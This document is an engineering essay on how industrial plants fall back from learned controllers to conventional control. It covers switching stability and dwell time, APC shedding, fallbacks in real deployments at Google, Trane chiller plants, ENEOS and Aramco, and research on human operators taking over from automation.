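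Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more authority over the process than the learned controller, since otherwise the fallback cannot undo what the learned controller did. In a process plant, both usually act through the same valve, so the simplest way to meet this requirement is to restrict the learned controller to part of the valve's range. If the learned controller could change the column's temperature by only 0.3 degrees a minute, the nine minutes would become eleven.

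#### Two pendulums

In an early example from 2003, Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues simulated a cart on a one-metre rail that had to keep a rod balanced upright (*Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller*). They evolved small neural networks to control it, normally 100 at a time over 500 generations. Some networks in every generation were likely to drop the rod, so a conventional "safe" controller took over whenever the cart was more than 10 centimetres from the centre, the rod leaned by more than 5.7 degrees, or either was moving too fast. The safe controller then had five seconds to recentre the cart for the next network.

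Sazonov and colleagues set these limits so that the safe controller could still recover if the system crossed one just after a check. Wider limits could have delayed the switch until the rod was falling too fast to catch, and much narrower ones would have left the networks too little room to learn. In 50 test runs, the rod never fell and the cart never hit the end of the rail. The finished networks averaged 49% less error in cart position and 21% less in rod angle than the safe controller. But the limits were a simple box around the balanced position, and Sazonov and colleagues write that guaranteeing recovery from every dangerous state needs further research.

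Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a physical pendulum and calculated the recoverable region. They approximated it as an ellipsoid

xᵀPx < 1

where x holds two angles and two speeds, and P sets the ellipsoid's shape. The value of xᵀPx is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. When a strong push left the neural controller losing its balance, the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which recovered.

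Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their estimate of the region was well inside the true one and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They checked the estimate by simulating states along its edge while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and they warn that such simulations may be infeasible for systems with many variables. Their pendulum has four variables, while a model of a 41-tray column has at least 41.

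Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that estimates of the recoverable region tend to be too small for nonlinear systems. Underestimating the region is safe, but it takes the learned controller out of service earlier than necessary. For a mobile robot, they calculated separate regions for different conditions in advance and let the monitor choose among several fallback controllers. A plant could similarly use different switching limits for high and low feed.

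### Why switching itself can be unstable

Two controllers that each work well alone can fail if control keeps passing between them. Suppose the column starts with a one-degree temperature error at the bottom. Each minute while in control, controller 1 halves the errors at the top and bottom but also adds twice the old bottom error to the top. Controller 2 halves both errors but adds twice the old top error to the bottom.

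| Minute | Controller 1 throughout (top, bottom) | Alternating every minute (top, bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |

Either controller alone eventually removes the error, but alternating between them multiplies it by about 4.5 every two minutes, because each controller takes over while the other's side effect is still large and then amplifies it. The side effects fade enough if each controller runs for at least five minutes at a time, while four minutes is slightly too short. With five minutes each, a ten-minute round reduces the one-degree error to about 0.4 degrees.

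This minimum period is the dwell time. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with the idea and with a looser version, average dwell time, which permits quick switches if they are rare enough.

Increasing the dwell time, which is how long each controller stays in charge, can make a system unstable if it is still below the safe minimum. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2021) gives an example that is stable whenever each controller stays in charge for at least 15 steps. When the controllers switch at regular intervals shorter than that, the system diverges at 6, 7, 8 and 14 steps and settles at all other intervals. An engineer who tested 10 steps successfully, then chose 14 to be safer, would make the system unstable.

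### A guarantee for learned linear controllers

Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, combined a threshold with a dwell time and proved what the combination guarantees. They describe the process as

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

where x is the deviation from target, u the control signal and w random noise, while A and B describe how the process responds. The learned controller applies u = K₁x. It is "uncertified", meaning that nobody has shown it to be stable. The fallback, u = K₀x, is cautious but stable. The switching rule is:

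1. Use K₁ while the size of x is below a threshold M.
2. When it reaches M, use K₀ for t steps.
3. Check the size of x again and return to step 1 or 2.

Lu and Mo assume a linear process, exact measurement of every variable in x, Gaussian noise and actuators without limits. Under these assumptions, they prove that the combined long-run average of squared deviations and squared control effort stays finite for any K₁.

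A one-variable example shows why. Suppose a bad learned controller multiplies the deviation by 1.5 at each step, the fallback halves it, and M is 10. The learned controller never acts on a deviation of 10 or more, so without noise it can never produce one above 15. Noise adds to the deviation, but the fallback shrinks whatever has accumulated. If the learned controller is stable, the rule reduces performance only slightly. With a suitable dwell time, the performance lost to unnecessary switches falls faster than exponentially as M rises.

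In Lu and Mo's two-variable simulation, the gain that the learned controller estimated from noisy data destabilised the system. Without a fallback, the deviation grew exponentially. With the threshold M set to 10 and a dwell of one step, the deviation oscillated around the threshold, because the learned controller returned as soon as it fell below 10 and drove it up again. With a dwell of 30 steps, a single switch to the fallback stabilised the system.

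The longer dwell may not explain all of the improvement. The learned controller kept re-estimating its gain during the run, so it may have improved by the time it resumed control. A fixed, destabilising policy would make the deviation grow again after every dwell.

The fallback in this simulation was also easy, since the process settles by itself and needed no control action (K₀ = 0). Lu and Mo also used K₀ = 0 in a larger test on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, and switching again kept the cost finite. Doing nothing would not work on the distillation column, whose boundary drifts unless something corrects it.

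Lu and Mo's later paper, *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022), changes the trigger so that the fallback takes over when the two controllers' signals differ by M or more. Any signal the learned controller applies is then within M of the fallback's, so the limit on the cost no longer depends on K₁. This part of the proof does not require the learned controller to be linear, so it should also cover a neural network, provided the process and the fallback are linear.

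A third paper, *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022), extends the method to incomplete, noisy measurements and to controllers with internal memory. Because the cost stays finite for any M and t, Lu and Mo suggest finding good values by trial and error.

That would be risky in a real plant, because a finite cost can still be far too high. The proven limit grows with

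(1 + ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀)²

where ρ₀ is close to 1 if the fallback reduces deviations slowly. The expression equals 6 when ρ₀ is 0.5 and 19,900 when it is 0.99. A plant with a sluggish fallback could therefore satisfy the theorem and still open its relief valve.

Real valves also have limits, so the proof fails for any process that drifts. Some deviations become too large to recover from, and Gaussian noise can in principle produce a deviation of any size. Real plants are also nonlinear, so a fallback that is stable at normal feed may be unstable at the higher feed a neural policy has set. The linear results are a good reason to use a threshold and a dwell time, but engineers still have to find their own plant's recoverable region at the operating points the learned controller uses.

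### Plants with less room for error

A learned controller that holds a process steadier lets the plant run closer to its limits. Suppose the column's pressure must stay below 3 bar. If the learned controller keeps the pressure within 0.05 bar of its target, the target can be 2.9 bar. A PI loop that lets the pressure vary by 0.2 bar needs a target below 2.8 bar. The fallback therefore needs its own setpoints. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) builds in a similar margin by giving its fallback, a model-predictive controller, limits 15% tighter than the real ones.

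Smaller buffers leave less time to recover. A tank with 30 cubic metres of free space can absorb a mismatch of one cubic metre a minute for half an hour. If engineers rely on the learned controller to balance the flows and install a tank with only 6 cubic metres free, the fallback has six minutes to correct the same mismatch. Conventional control may need longer than that. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a simulated chemical plant in which the ethylene feed pressure rose by 20%. The plant had not settled after 30 minutes under standard PID control, but it recovered in a few minutes under a learned procedure.

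The fallback in such a plant may have to begin with a cut in throughput. If operators reduce the column's feed from 150% to 130% of normal, the steam valve needs to be about 81% open instead of 93%, and a 10% rise in feed would then take it only to 89%. They have to reduce the feed gradually because the reduction is itself a disturbance. The units upstream also need somewhere to send the surplus. In a planned switch, the cut can come before the switch, while the learned controller is still running. If the controller is compromised, operators or a rule-based sequence must make the cut immediately after the switch.

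Sometimes no fallback is good enough. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a test in which a program chose the best permitted action for each of 20 simulated faults in a chemical process. The options included changing throughput, starting standby pumps and using emergency cooling. In the four cases where the condenser lost its cooling, no single action kept the process within safe limits, so the program escalated the problem. The test did not cover combinations of actions, which might have worked.

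*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), about the Large Hadron Collider, gives a sensible general rule that a system should keep running in a restricted mode only if that mode is demonstrably safe, and should otherwise shut down. Plant engineers should work out which fallback modes meet this test before they need one.

### Old tuning and shared equipment

The tuning of a loop that has been idle for years may no longer suit the plant. Tracking keeps the loop's integral term current but does not update its gain. Suppose a simplified loop adds 2 points of valve opening per degree of error at each correction, and each point used to warm the column by 0.4 degrees. A one-degree error then produces a correction of 0.8 degrees and leaves 0.2. If staff have since fitted a larger valve and each point now adds 1.2 degrees, the same loop corrects by 2.4 degrees and overshoots by 1.4. The next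 errors are 2.0 and 2.7 degrees, in alternating directions. If each point instead warms the column less than it used to, for example because a heat exchanger has fouled, the loop becomes sluggish. Running the plant on the fallback periodically, at more than one throughput, would reveal both problems and provide the data to retune the loop.

The conventional loop must also use the same valve as the learned controller, even if that valve sticks. If friction holds the valve until its signal has changed by 3 points, a loop whose integral term moves by 0.2 points a minute needs 15 minutes to free it. The valve may then jump too far, and the loop starts to oscillate slowly. The learned controller may have masked this fault by making larger moves. After the switch, operators may have to control the column by adjusting the feed instead.

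Faulty sensors can cause a similar problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene and a fast enough response among a backup's requirements. A PI loop that reads the same faulty thermometer as the learned controller lacks trustworthy observations. The monitor may also fail, since Al-Eryani proves that falsified measurements can void the switching guarantee unless enough trustworthy sensors remain.

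In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the recovery controller uses only a separate set of fallback measurements. For the column, these could come from a second thermometer that is wired directly to the local controller and not used by the learned controller. If its signal passed through the same converter or software as the first thermometer's, it would not be independent.

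### Handing control back

The conditions for returning control to the learned controller should be stricter than those for leaving it in charge. Nesti and colleagues switched to the fallback when xᵀPx reached 1, but switched back only when it fell below 0.1. Because xᵀPx is quadratic, the pendulum had to return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the fallback threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents a small disturbance from causing repeated switches.

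Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, return control to a robot's learned controller when two conditions hold: the dwell time has passed, and the next state predicted under the learned controller lies inside the fallback's safe region. This suits a controller that made a momentary mistake. In a plant, the same rule could return control to a compromised controller as soon as the temperature settled, so a person should have to approve the switch. For the column, reasonable conditions would be:

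- Staff have found and removed the cause of the fallback, and have checked the sensors against independent readings.
- The temperature has stayed near its setpoint for the full dwell time.
- The steam valve has enough room in both directions for the PI loop to take over again.
- The learned controller's proposed signals are close to those of the PI loop.

The last condition uses the same comparison as Lu and Mo's later trigger. A large difference between the signals does not always mean that something is wrong, since the learned controller may tend towards a different operating point. In that case, operators can move the column towards that point under conventional control, provided the PI loop can hold the column there, and compare the signals again.

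The learned controller needs new tests before it returns to service if unfamiliar conditions caused the fallback or engineers have retrained it. Jang and colleagues propose simulating a policy under an agreed mix of normal and stressful conditions, then approving it, rejecting it or abstaining. If the method abstains, the plant stays on the fallback. In simulations of a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method's guarantee covers only the agreed conditions, so the test should include whatever caused the fallback.

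A plant also needs a limit on how often control can return to the learned controller. Al-Eryani shows that an attacker who can push the process to the switching threshold can force a fallback at will, and an unresolved fault can also force fallbacks. If the learned controller trips again soon after its return, the plant should stay on conventional control until engineers know why.

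## What deployed learned controllers fall back to

Refineries and petrochemical plants have run APC above their PID loops since the 1980s, so they had dealt with the loss of a supervisory controller for decades before anyone installed a learned one. Much of the fallback design for the learned controllers now in service comes from APC. The main exception is the butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Japan, where the learned controller took over a task that no automatic loop had handled.

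### How plants shed APC

APC has traditionally run on its own server outside the DCS, which requires extra signals between the two. ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* lists these signals. Some show the server which loops will accept a setpoint and which have reached a limit. Another, the "heartbeat", shows the DCS that the server is still running. Each heartbeat restarts a timer in the DCS called a watchdog. If the timer runs out, the loops stop taking setpoints from the server and drop to a simpler mode, a change engineers call shedding. Emerson sells a version of APC that runs inside the DCS controllers and needs no watchdog.

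A heartbeat shows only that the server is running, and a compromised server can keep sending it alongside harmful setpoints. A watchdog therefore protects against crashes and broken links but not against most attacks.

A loop's settings determine what it does when it sheds. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, for a pressure transmitter with a built-in PID loop, describes a typical set of options. If no new setpoint arrives from the computer within a chosen time, the loop can shed to automatic, in which it keeps controlling to a setpoint entered by an operator, or to manual, in which it stops controlling until a person intervenes. The engineer also chooses whether the loop returns to computer control by itself once good signals resume. Automatic return is suitable when a network link drops out for a few seconds, but not when the controller has been compromised.

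Engineers also choose the starting values. In Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings*, when an interlock trips, a loop can hold its last output or move to a preset one. Its setpoint can stay the same, change to a preset value or take the latest measurement. A preset is safer when the last value may have come from an attacker.

Shedding to manual is dangerous if nobody notices. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a fired heater that nearly burnt during a plant start-up. When the measured temperature went above the top of its configured scale, the loop treated the reading as unreliable and shed to manual by default. That default makes sense when a broken thermometer reads falsely high, because a working loop would cut the fuel for no reason, but this heater really was too hot. The loop held its last output, which was enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and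 the crew was too busy to notice the mode change.

The "use uncertain as good" setting would have prevented this, but it is off by default. John Rezabek, who wrote the account, doubts that many of the people now supporting these systems know about it, because the engineers who asked for such options have moved on or retired. A plant that adds a learned controller inherits all these settings, and someone has to check them loop by loop.

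### How much of the time APC is on

APC use is usually measured by the service factor, the percentage of time it is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites an average of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. If the downtime were spread evenly, each controller would be off for 51 days a year at the Shell average and 84 at the Solomon average. But 77% could also come from plants where nearly a quarter of the controllers were permanently off and the rest never stopped. Crews whose controllers never stopped would get almost no practice running without APC, although 84 days a year would give them plenty.

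A high figure doesn't show that the controller is helping much, either. Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* warns that applications commonly stay on while performing badly, and operators can also narrow a controller's limits until it can barely act.

According to Oil & Gas Journal, 25% of APC projects fail within months of commissioning and another 40% within about three years, for lack of support and monitoring. An older article in Control Global says that about 65% of projects are switched off by their second or third year if the models are not regularly maintained. The two claims may share a source, since the Oil & Gas Journal figures also add up to 65%. That article also leads into a case study of monitoring software, so there was some incentive to emphasize failures.

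Controllers are mostly disabled for mundane reasons, such as a heat exchanger fouling so that the model no longer fits, an analyser having problems, or the engineers who built the application leaving. Operators quickly shut off a controller that pushes the process towards limits they do not understand. Staff sometimes unfairly blame advanced process control (APC) for an incident and disable it, according to *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations*, and eventually nobody remembers it was there.

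This is good evidence that plants can run on their PID loops for long periods, but weaker evidence that the loops are in good condition. Oil & Gas Journal cites several studies in which 40% to 80% of a plant's basic loops had room for significant improvement, and reports that one maintenance worker may look after several hundred loops.

The plant also loses coordination when APC sheds. For example, APC can change the feed or reflux when a column's steam valve is fully open, according to AIChE's *A Practical Guide to Dynamic Matrix Control* (2025). Once APC sheds, an operator has to make such adjustments.

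### Google's data centres

Google's cooling controller began as an adviser. From 2016 it recommended settings and operators carried them out, but the operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that acted directly. Every five minutes it works through the same cycle:

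1. Software in Google's cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that would break its safety constraints or about which it has low confidence, and picks the most efficient of the rest.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

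The local check still works if someone has tampered with the cloud software, because the second set of constraints is on site. It cannot catch a harmful command that is within the limits.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and on-site rules then take over. If the controller violates a safety constraint, the system automatically and smoothly switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. They do not say whether this state is a set of fixed safe settings, the same on-site rules, or something else, which would matter if the failover lasted for hours on a hot afternoon.

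Google also limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. A narrow range should make fallback easier, because the rules take over in conditions close to those they normally handle. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would have required rechecking the rules at each new extreme.

The controller improved on the site's historical efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. Little has been published about it since. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's cooling AI as deployed across the company's global fleet, but quotes savings from 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also treats the 2016 result, a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy, as the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that such figures are not always comparable. None of these accounts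 covers how often a data centre has had to fail over or what happened when it did.

### Two chiller plants that changed controllers every day

The DeepMind, Google and Trane trials in 2021 are much better documented. Luo and colleagues adapted Google's algorithm to two chiller plants, one at a university campus and the other at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane modified the building management systems it had supplied so that they could switch safely between their own rule-based sequence and external recommendations.

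The rule-based sequence controlled the plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations whenever it was ready, but they took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also disable it manually if they disliked its recommendations. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume.

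The learned controller was sometimes "kicked out", as Luo and colleagues put it. Its actions had to satisfy 59 constraints, some based on values the facility manager had chosen, and at times these conflicted so that no action was permitted. Faulty data caused other withdrawals, and the team sometimes discovered a sensor problem only because the controller had lost control of the plant. These were ordinary engineering failures rather than emergencies, and the rules were available to take over each time. Luo and colleagues do not say how many withdrawals there were.

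Automatically switching back to rule-based control does not necessarily end a constraint violation. On average, the learned controller met its 24 constraints on temperatures, flows and other measurements about as often as the rule-based sequence did, and in some periods both violated limits that the team had set too tight.

To compare learned and conventional control fairly, Luo and colleagues alternated them daily for about three months at each site. With a pause at one site, that made somewhat fewer than 180 planned handovers, about half of them from learned to conventional control. They describe none that harmed the equipment or the occupants. This is probably the longest public record of repeated fallback from a learned controller, and it shows that a well-prepared building can switch to conventional control routinely.

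The analysis excludes the two hours after every handover so that the effects of one controller don't count towards the other's results. That was the right choice for measuring energy savings, but it left out the data that would show how far temperatures strayed after a switch and how long they took to settle. Two hours may have been about right for this equipment, since another constraint stopped chillers from turning on and off more than once in that time. Because of that constraint, a controller that takes over with one chiller too many running may not be able to turn it off for a while.

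The trial also shows why returning to the learned controller can be harder after a long period on the fallback. The team retrained the model every day, but only on data from days when the learned controller was running, because the rules varied their settings too little to produce much useful training data. A month on the rules would therefore have added nothing to the model's training, even if someone had cleaned a heat exchanger or recalibrated the sensors in the meantime.

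### The column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials and its supplier Yokogawa chose this column because they did not want to replace automatic loops that already worked well. According to Yokogawa (2022), the operators who used to set the column's two valves had to keep the liquid level steady while replacing as much steam as possible with waste heat, and rain or snow could quickly upset the balance.

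The companies trained the controller on a simulator and checked it against past and live plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators reviewed each one and typed in the settings they accepted. FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster agency, describes this stage in its collection of examples of AI in plants. In the collection's entry for a different system, built by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the controller must give a warning when it has left the range it was trained on. The column's entry lists no such warning. That was reasonable while an operator reviewed every setting, but the omission matters more once the controller acts alone.

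From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The run ended for the plant's annual maintenance, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that several operators phoned during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A plant needs a clearer rule that lets an operator who suspects an attack stop the controller without phoning a colleague first.

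PROCESS Worldwide reported that ENEOS formally adopted the controller after almost a year of further testing. Control Global reported that by 2026 it had run for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, "without model-related problems". Under that wording, the controller could still have been withdrawn for other reasons, such as a failed server or network link. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and the other detailed accounts come from the two companies or from interviews with their staff.

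The DCS, its alarms and its interlocks keep working if operators stop the AI, but the operators then have to set the two valves themselves. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, the AI replaces about 35,000 manual rounds a year. Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* quotes a Yokogawa executive as saying that the work needed intervention around the clock before the AI took over, and that afterwards "the operator did not need to do anything". Staff at the plant also say that a person cannot operate both valves at once, as the AI does. The fallback is therefore a demanding manual task. Each year fewer operators will have done it recently, and some newer ones may never have done it.

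The process tolerates imperfect control fairly well. Before the AI was installed, the column made acceptable product most of the time, with occasional brief upsets. An experienced crew could presumably run it that way again, using more steam and doing more work.

ENEOS has two intermediate options that the public accounts do not present as fallbacks. Operators could go back to typing in the AI's recommendations, as they did for six months, which would help if the model was sound but the link carrying its commands had failed. They could also reload an earlier model, which the plant's staff have said they would do if a new version disappointed them. Neither option would help if an attacker controlled the server that runs the models.

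### Newer and larger systems

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers from Yokogawa now run the acid gas removal unit together. The unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with a liquid called amine, then heats the amine with steam so it can be reused. In initial results, Yokogawa (2025) reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The evaluation was still under way at the time.

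The announcement says that the controllers use the existing safety functions of the plant's DCS, but not what takes over if they stop. Since operators used to intervene often, the fallback may be a mixture of PID loops and manual work. The controllers are also coordinated, so if operators withdraw only one, the others have to work alongside a PID loop or a person, a combination their training may not have covered. Yokogawa introduced the system in three phases, section by section, so the engineers may have some experience of running only part of it.

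There is much less evidence from power grids. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that researchers rarely use reinforcement learning on real equipment, and then mainly for low-risk jobs such as managing energy in buildings. Work on the grid itself is mostly done in simulation.

### What it costs to run without the learned controller

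Companies report how much a learned controller saves, but the cost of fallback is a larger percentage. If the controller cuts consumption by a fraction s, going back raises it by

s / (1 − s)

A column that used 100 tonnes of steam under manual control and 60 under the AI needs 40 more tonnes after fallback, or 67% more than under the AI. The table shows the same calculation for the published savings, assuming that the plant returns to its old performance.

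| Controller | Where the model runs | What it controls | What replaces it | Extra consumption after fallback | Unplanned withdrawal reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | Often a server outside the DCS | Setpoints of PID loops | The same loops on fixed setpoints | Varies by plant | Yes, commonly |
| Google data centres | Google's cloud | Cooling equipment | On-site rules | About 43% more energy per unit of cooling | No |
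| Two chiller plants | Outside the building management system | Setpoints, and how many machines run | The building's rule-based sequence | About 10% and 15% more energy | Yes, without a count |
| ENEOS Materials column | Not stated; linked to the DCS | Two valves | An operator | About 67% more steam | No |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not stated; linked to the DCS | Acid gas removal | Not stated | 11% to 18% more amine and steam | No |

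The chiller plants' figures, which come from savings of 9% and 13%, are the most reliable because Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers in the same season and at similar temperatures and loads. The team had also tuned the rules beforehand, so the fallback was better than at an average site. Google compared its controller with past operation, when other conditions may also have been different. The ENEOS figure is a comparison with manual control reported by the companies.

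The energy penalty of a fallback also depends on when it happens. In the chiller trials, the learned controller saved the least energy in hot weather and under heavy load, when the plant had little spare capacity and most of the equipment had to run hard under any controller. The penalty for losing it is therefore smallest in those conditions. If a similar pattern holds in data centres, the penalty during a heatwave would be smaller than the 43% in the table.

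Using extra steam or electricity for a few days mostly just costs money. It becomes an operating problem if the plant has since reassigned or removed the capacity it freed. If the ENEOS site had given the column's spare steam to a new unit or retired a boiler, the operators who took over the valves might be unable to get 67% more steam, and would have to cut production or shut down the new unit. A site that wants to keep its fallback has to hold that capacity in reserve, which reduces the saving.

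Engineers can reduce the penalty of falling back by copying what the learned controller has discovered into the fallback. Google's operators learned from their system to spread the cooling load over more machines. In the chiller trials, the rules kept a fixed temperature setpoint for the water that carries heat away from the chillers. The learned controller often made this water colder, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. A rule that lowers the setpoint in cool weather would be easy to write and would keep some of the saving when the learned controller is off.

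## Experiments on people taking over from automation

If no conventional loop can do a learned controller's work, as on the ENEOS column, a person has to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves that person badly prepared, because someone who has only been watching a process does not know its present state well enough to take control, and someone who rarely controls it by hand loses the skill. An operator who ran the column manually yesterday still has the skill but may not know what the column has done in the past hour. Researchers can test for this missing knowledge in a single session, whereas skill fades over months or years.

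### What a monitoring operator does not know

An operator controlling a process keeps in mind the current readings and also what Bainbridge describes as the results of predictions and decisions already made, including what the operator plans to do next. For example, an operator who has just cut the steam to a column because the column was too hot expects the temperature to keep falling for several minutes and leaves the valve alone. Someone who takes over at that moment sees only the falling temperature and may open the valve again.

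Operators need time to build this knowledge. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This habit does not establish a minimum time, but it takes longer than the nine minutes in which a misbehaving learned controller could push the column beyond recovery. An operator who knows nothing about the last hour would have to act on little more than the current readings.

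Asking operators to watch more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heat exchanger fouls, a learned controller might open the steam valve from 62% to 80% over two weeks to keep the temperature at 150 °C. The operator sees a steady temperature until the controller stops or the valve is fully open.

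Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the process can go wrong. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Manual takeover is feasible if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. For cases in between, operators can "buy time" with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking. On the column, this might mean cutting the feed and setting the steam valve to a known position before diagnosing the fault. Operators would need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and the response would have to suit every kind of failure they might face.

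### Experiments that vary the amount of automation

Bainbridge's paper was an argument with few measurements. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what it implied, took longer to decide after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of the loss was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following it. Researchers call the resulting difficulty in taking over the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

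One experiment cannot show how general the problem is, especially when its navigation task is so unlike running a distillation column. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when a machine does more of the work or does later stages of it. A high-temperature alarm has a low degree of automation, while a learned controller that chooses and makes every valve movement has a high one.

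Each study had to measure performance on the automated task and either performance after the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less work to do, but performed worse after a failure and had less situation awareness. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

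The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. For each study, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation from low to high and ranked the results, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. With the usual correction for ties,

τ = (C − D) / √[N(N − T)]

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, and T the number with tied results. Suppose a study compares three degrees, and people recover significantly worse under the highest than under the other two, which tie. Then C is 0, D is 2, N is 3 and T is 1, so τ is −2/√6, or −0.82.

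This calculation shows the direction of an effect but not its size. A two-second delay and a two-minute delay could both give −0.82. A small study can also miss a real difference, in which case it counts as 0.

The bigger problem for plants is that, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, only 4 of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. For routine performance, the four studies' values ranged from −0.82 to 1. Only one, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of air traffic controllers, had a value for performance after a return to manual control, and it was 0. That 0 is not clear evidence of no effect, because the 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, though the difference could have been chance (p = 0.14).

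Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions about simple work. It is fairly good evidence that people with a few hours' training recover less well from a failure when more of the task was automated, but it provides almost no evidence about experienced plant operators.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from a long series of simulator experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list experiments from 1997 onwards. They then tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant.

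Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system. Each crew ran the scenario manually and with three degrees of automation, using a different version each time. The scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system that took about 30 minutes and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the crew had to close a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor trip reactivated the relief system. The crew had to deal with the stuck valve again, quickly enough to limit the loss of coolant.

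More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the fault. Their situation awareness went up, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. This effect was large. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores once stable differences between crews were removed.

#### The objections

Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their objection that matters most for fallback is that the fault was in a valve, while the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. A procedure system that keeps working could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. On the column, the equivalent would be a steam valve that sticks while the learned controller is still running, whereas fallback begins when the controller stops or can no longer be trusted.

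The distinction is not absolute, because the stuck valve also stopped the procedure system from continuing, so the crew had to act. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly weakens the conclusions researchers can draw. If a faulty thermometer misleads a learned controller, the controller's software may be working as designed, but the operators still have to take over.

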